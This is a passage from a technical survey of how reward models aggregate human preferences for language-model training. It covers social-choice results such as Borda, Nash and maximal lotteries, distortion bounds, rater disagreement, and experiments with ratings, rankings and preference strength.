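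Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, while the 40% value them at 1, 3 and 2. The averages are 6.4, 4.2 and 0.8, so A is best. If the 60% instead value them at 3, 2 and 1, and the 40% at 0, 10 and 5, the averages are 1.8, 5.2 and 2.6, and B is best. Both groups rank the answers the same way in both cases, so their comparisons can't be used to determine which answer has the highest average.

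Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value across raters using comparisons alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that have no information about the raters. Bradley-Terry scores give the right order if raters' departures from the average value are independent from answer to answer and follow the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable for random error but poor for groups of raters with different values.

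Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from seeing it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing the information adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

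Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data, with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an answer at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value was still its number. The average win rate, however, falls from about 90% just below 0.8 to about 45% at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values. To address this, they propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that disputed answers stand out.

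### Why raters can gain by misreporting

In the example, the 60% who want A can make it score highest by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Each false claim lowers B's average win rate, which falls below A's 60% once more than a third of A's supporters, or a fifth of all raters, do this. None of them has to change their vote between A and B.

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count is open to tactical voting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the same is true of any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

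Paid contractors have little reason to try this, since they may never use the finished model. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, because they are affected by the result and can coordinate with each other.

### The Nash objective and maximal lotteries

The Nash objective replaces scores with contests between policies. To compare policies π and π′, draw an answer from each and ask how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer the first. Call this probability P(π ≻ π′). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy with the best worst-case result:

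π\* = argmax over π of [ the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every rival, because it wins only half the time against a copy of itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee at least 50%. If two players both use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by switching.

In the example, the solution is to give A every time. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so no mixture of answers can beat it, and removing C doesn't change the solution.

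The Nash objective corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which goes back to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. The rule picks the winner at random, using probabilities that no other lottery can beat in a majority comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the correspondence and proposes the rule as a replacement for standard RLHF. They argue that it respects majorities and is robust to irrelevant options. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of Kenneth Arrow's conditions, but they cite a theorem that maximal lotteries is the only lottery rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of them.

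Following the majority can leave a large minority with their last choice. The Nash policy always gives A, which 40% of raters rank last, even though B is everyone's first or second choice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, the Nash policy always gives the same answer if and only if a majority prefers that answer to each alternative.

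A preference cycle is the simplest case without a winner. Suppose 34% of raters rank A, B, C, 33% rank B, C, A, and 33% rank C, A, B. About two-thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Nash policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. The Bradley-Terry scores put A only 0.013 ahead of B, but a policy that maximised the score would always give A. If 1% of raters moved from the first group to the second, the same policy would always give B.

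Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash objective is more stable, but the KL penalty narrows the difference. With the penalty's constant at 0.05, A's tiny lead multiplies the odds of A over B by only about 1.3.

Maximising reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers that score 2.20, 0.69 and 0. An unrestricted policy would always give the first answer under either objective. But suppose the policy has to give the worst answer twice as often as the best one, as a strong KL penalty might in effect require. This mixture of best and worst answers has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle answer. Yet raters would prefer the middle answer to the mixture 50.5% of the time. This happens because average reward includes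 the full size of the best answer's lead, while win rate counts every win equally.

### Distortion, or how much average value a method can lose

If neither rule is best for every population, a natural test is how badly each can fail. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work this out for raters whose choices are partly random. Each rater values every answer between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

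σ( β · (u(x) − u(y)) ),

where u(x) and u(y) are that rater's own values. Here β measures how reliably choices follow values, and has nothing to do with the constant in the KL penalty. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip. At β = 4.6 a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases.

The distortion of a method is the highest average value that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average value of the policy that the method produces, in the worst possible population. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. For large β and unlimited data, the results are:

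| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash objective | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
| Best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater | About β/2 | About β/2 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. At β = 4.6, the exact distortion for the Nash objective is 2.34, so its policy always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. Without a KL limit, RLHF's guarantee is the square of that distortion, about 5.5, which means at least 18% of the best average.

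An example adapted from their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. In it, β = 4.6, and 2.3% of raters value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so raters split 50-50 on every pair of answers. The special answer therefore can't be identified from the data, although its average value is 2.34 times that of any other answer.

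These raters' absolute loss from missing the special answer is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is highest when nearly everyone is nearly indifferent. If the larger group valued the other answers at 0.5 instead, an even split would require 45% of raters to favour the special answer. The ratio would fall to 1.67, but the loss would rise to 0.18. A higher distortion can therefore come with a smaller loss.

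RLHF's exponential distortion arises differently. Suppose 95% of raters value a popular answer at 1, a plain one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0, while the other 5% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. With β still at 4.6, raters prefer the plain answer to the niche one about 70% of the time. But against the popular answer, the niche answer wins 5.9% of the time and the plain one only 5.1%. If the popular answer appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as each of the others, these two win rates largely determine the scores, and the niche answer scores higher than the plain one.

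The mistake is harmless as long as the policy can give the popular answer, which scores far higher than the plain and niche answers. But suppose the starting model almost never gives the popular answer and divides its answers evenly between the other two. A KL limit can then prevent the policy from moving to the popular answer while letting it move freely between the plain and niche ones. RLHF moves to the niche answer, which has an average value of 0.05, instead of the plain one, which has an average of 0.21. The Nash objective chooses the plain answer because it wins the direct comparison. In examples of this kind, the gap can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together rather than independently, the gap has no limit.

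These failures occur only when the answers that people compare differ greatly from the answers that the policy can give. Developers often avoid the largest mismatches by collecting comparisons of their own model's answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about β for RLHF's distortion when the two sets of answers match, and they leave open how much higher it can go.

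### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, then it does.

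The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the 60-40 example, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but B has the highest Borda score.

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry reward models can fail both axioms when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A smaller version of their construction has four answers and two features:

| | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
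| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

For 70% of raters, detail has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 30% only want short answers, so their weights are −1 and 0, and they rank the answers D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for detail and 0.23 for accuracy, which put C slightly above D. Because C and D are so alike, ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit, and the other comparisons determine the weights.

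The proof covers many loss functions besides the Bradley-Terry one, but it requires the features to be fixed. The last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum of features. Training normally adjusts the layers below it too, and these could learn to tell C from D. The result therefore applies most directly when developers train only the last layer.

Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the answer that beats the most others by a majority, among those the features allow there, without contradicting a unanimous preference. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would outperform existing RLHF. The rule determines only the order of the answers, while policy-gradient training also depends on the sizes of the scores. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes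 the assumption of a weighted sum to study what would be lost by enforcing the axioms.

### Cycles in groups

A group can have a preference cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking, as the example with three nearly equal groups showed. No set of scores can then agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues estimated how common cycles are among three answers by generating populations with random shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of these populations had a cycle.

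With more answers, cycles become almost certain. In the simplest case, three raters rank everything at random, and their rankings form a cycle over any given three answers with probability 1/18. Sixty-four answers contain 21 non-overlapping sets of three, whose rankings are independent. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 1 − (17/18)^21, or about 70%. For 300 answers, this lower bound is about 99.7%.

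Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a cycle also approaches 1 exponentially fast when raters tend to favour the same answers. They conclude that a reward model can't fully capture human preferences. Their theorem is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the cycles come from the limited number of raters. Under their formula for how raters form rankings, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If more raters judged the same answers, the results would approach the Bradley-Terry percentages and the cycles would disappear, unless some answers were exactly tied.

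The theorem also assumes that every answer has at least some fixed minimum chance of beating any other, however many answers there are. But the possible answers include gibberish, which almost never beats a fluent reply. Cycles among bad answers also hardly matter if the policy gives good ones.

### Hidden groups of raters

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This could happen if they all shared tastes but made mistakes in 16% of their judgements, or if they formed two groups, of 84% and 16%, who disagreed about everything. Judgements on every pair of answers would split 84 to 16 either way, so pooled comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

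Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison from each rater can't in general identify groups with different preferences, however many raters there are. Suppose half of all raters want the longest possible answer and half want the shortest. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, every pair splits 50-50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Asking each rater to pick a favourite of the three distinguishes the two cases. Half of the divided raters pick the short answer, half pick the long one and none pick the medium one, while raters who don't care about length pick each answer a third of the time.

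In a 2012 economics paper, Jeremy Fox and three colleagues proved that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of tastes in a standard model of consumer choice. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF, where it assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the answers people see don't depend on their tastes.

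Ordinary comparisons can also reveal a rater's tastes if the rater makes many of them and the dataset records who made each one. The number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has many. Real datasets often have very few judgements per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites one with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Rankings are easier to obtain, since InstructGPT's contractors already produced them. But the standard loss splits each ranking into pairs and uses only how often each answer wins, which discards the information that could identify groups of raters.

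Extracting that information is still hard. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and took one judgement from each rater. They then sorted the raters into likely groups and trained a policy for each group. When raters chose between two options, the policies predicted the preferences of the opposite types 52% and 55% of the time. With three options, accuracy rose to 58% for both opposite types but fell slightly for the third type, from 65% to 63%. When the types were known and the training data was plentiful, accuracy for the opposite types was 76% and 77%.

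Raters can also split evenly because they had no preference but were forced to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when repeating questions and letting raters abstain can distinguish such forced choices from lasting differences between raters.

### When the choice of rule matters

If Bradley-Terry scores match the pooled win rates exactly, a majority prefers the highest-scoring answer to each of the others. The Borda count, the rule of Ge and colleagues and a Nash policy with no KL limit would then all choose that answer, provided the model's features allow it to rank first. These methods can disagree only if the win rates depart from Bradley-Terry or if the model or the policy is constrained.

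Xing found that such departures were tiny in the Chatbot Arena votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top chatbot on the site's leaderboard could in theory be far less useful on average than another. Xing's result suggests that a different voting rule would change little on Chatbot Arena. But those votes combine many prompts, and people may divide much more sharply over answers to a single moral or political question.

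A close fit doesn't protect minorities with strong preferences either. The Pell Grant example has only two options, and win rates between two options always fit Bradley-Terry. The Borda count, majority voting and the Nash objective would all favour the choice of the 80% and leave the information out. To learn that it was worth including, the developers would have to ask each user how much it mattered to them, or find out which users had low incomes. They would also have to decide how much weight to give strong feelings, since Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

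## Experiments on what to ask people: ratings, comparisons and rankings

A choice between two answers does not show how strongly a person prefers one, or how they would rank a longer list. Developers can also ask people to rate each answer, rank several, or say how much better one answer is than another. These questions add information only if people answer them reliably and the training method can use the replies.

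### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73% agreement among researchers who judged summaries in an earlier project.

Other studies report agreement rates from about 60% to about 80%. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. The fourth person matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called the answers equal. *TaP* (2025), on generating preference data automatically, reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on a dataset that people and language models labelled together, reports 81% on objective matters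 and 76% on subjective ones for people working without AI help. Part of the spread probably comes from the task, since people agree less often when they are allowed to call two answers equal.

Cleaning the data can make agreement look much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements of most pairs on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". It measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. Keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Then dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Much of this rise is automatic, because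 removing the outliers leaves judgements that are closer together.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they now found the answers about equal. The sample is very small, but the 73.9% figure is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from unstable judgements instead of lasting differences in taste.

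Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that unstable judgements don't average out. In two datasets, they found that raters who judged similar prompts inconsistently also leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

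### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings and comparisons of the same answers often give different results. Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. They turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer had the higher rating. The table compares the two sets of results as percentages of 500 pairs.

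| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. For 45% of pairs, one method found a winner and the other found a tie, and for 14.2% they picked opposite winners. Where both picked a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. The headline figure of 60% disagreement therefore overstates how much the two methods contradict each other. Still, two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals for each label would match on about 33% of pairs, so 40.6% is not much better than chance.

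Ties were common partly because about 80% of the answers were rated above 4, which left raters few numbers to tell them apart. The people comparing answers and the people rating them also paid attention to different things. In one case, those comparing preferred an answer because it was dense, while those rating marked it down for the same reason.

Because different people did the two tasks, the mismatch reflects both the effect of the question and ordinary disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues instead showed each rater both answers, asked for a rating of each from 1 to 5, and then asked for a comparison. Differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same rating, people still preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the ratings missed. The correlation may be high partly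 because raters wanted their comparisons to fit their ratings, and partly because outlying judgements were removed.

Seeing both answers at once may affect the preferences people express more than giving a number does. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown side by side. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from ratings of the same answers shown separately.

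Whether people are asked for ratings or comparisons also affects how much a reward model appears to help. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements for both because they had too little human data. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The small model won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. But when people rated the answers instead of comparing them, the gains were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons had a large advantage only when people also judged the results by comparison.

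### Choosing the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between rating and ranking. A person sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest on some quality. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B against C. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

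Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. They used each method to collect about 64,000 judgements of how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. To measure reliability, they split each set of judgements randomly into halves, ranked the terms from each half separately, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many judgements.

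The gap was much wider for phrases that are harder to judge. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. Individual ratings were also unstable. When the same person rated a term again minutes or days later, the rating changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

These results may not carry over to language models. A rater can take in four phrases at a glance, but has to read 1,200 words to choose between four 300-word answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the two methods by number of judgements, not by time. On the other hand, answers from a language model are more complex than any of these phrases, and ratings did worst on complex phrases.

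### Whether one person's preferences form cycles

A single-score reward model cannot represent a preference cycle. Groups can produce cycles even when each member's preferences are consistent, so whether individuals also have them is a separate question.

The classic evidence that people's preferences can form a cycle comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five, which ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Some people chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, because they overlooked the small difference in the odds. The same people chose the gamble that was more likely to win when the two came from opposite ends of the series, where the difference in the odds was obvious, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected eight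 of 18 volunteers for the main experiment because an earlier session suggested they would choose this way, so the results can't show how common such cycles are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Their main objection is that a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next, which makes cycles hard to identify. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, 60% of the time each. The majorities form a cycle, but the person may have a consistent ranking on every occasion and change it between occasions. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so changing rankings can only explain percentages that add up to 200% or less. They can therefore explain three choices made 60% of the time, which add up to 180%, but not three made 70% of the time, which add up to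 210%. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that the data from many of the studies were consistent with changing but transitive preferences, and that there was no clear evidence of cycles in individuals.

A single-score reward model can't reproduce the 60% cycle, whichever explanation is right. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' own choices, explaining apparent cycles as a mixture of several coherent orderings.

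There seems to be no published measurement of how often one person's judgements of language-model answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of data:

- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but tested only AI judges, not the people, for transitivity.
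- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses cycles that its researchers built from ratings by changing the criterion between pairs. One answer might beat a second on honesty, for example, while the second beats a third on helpfulness.
- *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among lower-ranked chatbots in Chatbot Arena votes, which pool many people and prompts. In a selection of chatbots from the same site, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found no complete ordering, but GPT-4 still beat every other model.

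Measuring cycles in individual people's preferences would require each person to judge every pair among three or more answers several times. Judging each pair once isn't enough, because random choices between three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. The unstable "slightly better" judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that accidental cycles would be common among similar answers.

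Developers can also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human preferences as often intransitive, yet its method corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This removes mistakes but would also remove any genuine cycles.

### Training on rankings

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings to speed up data collection. A contractor who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, though probably more than once, whereas 36 separate comparisons would present 72.

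The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 independent comparisons, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking holds at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no replies. Because the pairs overlap so much, Ouyang and colleagues had to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch to prevent overfitting, which made the model much more accurate on unseen comparisons. Reward models overfit easily in general, and Lambert notes that developers most commonly train them for only one pass over the data.

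The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a single observation. It pictures a person choosing the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For three answers,

P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing A first is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The chance of then choosing B over C is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. The probability of the order A, B, C is the product of the two, about 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

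Splitting the ranking into pairs gives a slightly different result. The Bradley-Terry probabilities for A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and their product is 0.47. The results differ because treating the pairs as independent assigns a total probability of about 0.13 to the two possible cycles, which no ranking can contain.

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan compared the two approaches mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). If people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, InstructGPT's method and fitting whole rankings both converge on the true scores as data accumulate, but fitting whole rankings eventually needs less data for the same precision.

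Listwise methods can also train the policy directly. *LiPO* (2024), from researchers at Google, extends DPO from pairs to lists of answers with quality labels. Its best version still uses pairs, but gives a pair more weight when the two answers differ greatly in quality, and when swapping them would change the top of the list. It beat DPO and related methods on several preference tasks. Since the method uses the size of the quality labels as well as their order, these results don't show how much rankings alone help.

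All these methods still assign one score to each answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that Plackett-Luce models assume transitive preferences, just as Bradley-Terry models do. Rankings can help identify groups of raters with different tastes, but only if the training method is designed to find them.

### Training on the strength of a preference

Raters can say how much better an answer is without changing the form of the reward model. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta asked its raters to choose between four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. It then subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

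loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

If a chosen answer scores 1.2 and a rejected one scores 0.4, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1. With the margin, training pushes the scores apart more strongly, and their difference no longer equals the log-odds that people choose one answer over the other.

The margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the answers were clearly different (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*). Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 (2024), reporting that the improvement shrank with more data.

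Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead, using 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is equivalent to including each "much better" pair three times in the data. It gives pairs with stronger preferences more influence but doesn't require a minimum gap between the scores.

Chittepu and colleagues ask a judge which of two preferences is stronger, such as A over B or C over D, rather than asking for a strength on a scale. If A over B is stronger, training uses the current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. In their most realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged random pairings of 5,000 preferences. A larger reward model scored the resulting policy's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time. The figure was 56.9% for a policy trained with margins from numerical scores and 50.7% for one trained with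 a loss multiplied by strength. The scores and labels all came from language models, and nobody has shown that people could answer such questions reliably.

Chittepu and colleagues also found that a model with higher held-out accuracy can produce answers that win less often. One version of their method, which compared every preference with two weaker ones, predicted 80.0% of unseen comparisons, against 71.2% for ordinary DPO. Its answers won 57.8% of the time, while a version that paired preferences at random won 62.4% of the time with an accuracy of only 71.1%. The more accurate version did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. Its accuracy rose slightly when they replaced its labels with random ones, so its advantage in accuracy probably came from how they had selected the pairs.

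### Bradley-Terry and regression on the same answers

Ratings allow a different kind of training, called regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the rating itself. The usual loss is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Earlier comparisons of regression with Bradley-Terry used different prompts or answers for each method. Wang and colleagues collected preferences between pairs of answers that already had ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, to test both methods on matched data.

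They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs, and also tried training with Bradley-Terry after regression. The table gives scores on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. In each task a model picks the better of two answers, and the model's score is its average accuracy over four categories.

| Training method | Directly from Llama 3.1 | After regression |
|---|---|---|
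| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The 0.3-point difference between regression and the best Bradley-Terry version is too small to matter, because the sampling error with about 3,000 tasks is roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses the strength of preferences. Combining both kinds of data gave the best result, and moving the combined model's parameters further in the direction that training had moved them raised the score to 94.1.

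Using preference strength made almost no difference in DPO training. On Arena Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, the ordinary version scored 52.8, the version with a margin 52.6, and the version weighted by strength 52.9. Higher accuracy in a reward model may therefore matter less than the table suggests, although DPO doesn't test the reward models themselves.

A practical advantage of ratings is that their scale means the same thing for every prompt. The regression model's scores usually fall between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and only differences between answers to the same prompt were meaningful. A developer who wants to discard all poor answers from a dataset can therefore set a threshold with the regression model but not with the Bradley-Terry model. Both models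 return one score for each answer, but Wang and colleagues also tried a model that predicts five qualities at once, which scored 92.4 on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models performed less well when trained on comparisons derived from ratings alone than on comparisons people made directly. This fits their finding that people often prefer one of two answers with the same rating.

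### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect record of which answer people prefer on each prompt doesn't show which prompts matter most. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this prevents any training method that uses only such choices from always finding the best policy. Suppose one policy gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their choices produce identical data, so any method gives them the same policy, which must be the wrong one for one of them.

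The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues concerns averaging the values of many raters, whereas here even one person's comparisons are insufficient. The proof assumes that each choice is certain. The Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from how often people choose an answer, but this frequency can be a poor guide to importance, as the typing error and the dangerous dose illustrated.

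Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. The reward model then learns scores whose differences match the amounts, by minimising

( r(better) − r(worse) − w )²,

where w is the amount for that pair. An improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each, which is not true of steps on a rating scale. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted this loss to DPO and used that version in their experiments.

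In the most direct test, two policies differed on only three prompts, so a rater could say which policy they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts was right 91.7% of the time and DPO was right 33.3% of the time.

In a simulation with a larger model, the average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. But the simulation used exact amounts, without the errors that real ones contain.

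With real amounts, the new method and DPO predicted people's choices about equally well, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each comparison was weighted by its amount, the new method scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. The new method, which trains on the amounts, did better than DPO on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Whitfill and Slocum intended this trade-off, but several of these figures are close to chance. On Arena Hard, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

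The payments were also hypothetical, and people often state larger amounts than they would actually pay. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they care overall. Without this correction, amounts of money would be a poor guide in cases like the Pell Grant chatbot, where the students who need the information most have the least money to pay for it.

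## Experiments with models that compare answers in pairs

Preference models built from rankings, ratings or payments still give each answer one score. A pairwise preference model compares two answers directly, so it can also represent preference cycles. In experiments so far, pairwise models have easily beaten single-score models on artificial cycles, but they have usually won by only a point or two on ordinary benchmarks.

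### Reading both answers together

The most direct design puts both answers into one input. PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin introduced in *LLM-Blender* (2023), joins the prompt and the two answers into one text with separators between them. An output layer then predicts which answer is better. The pairwise model in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong and colleagues, 2024) works the same way. Munos and colleagues instead prompted a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries and reply 1 or 2. Each model processes both answers together, so it can detect, for example, that they give different dates for the same event.

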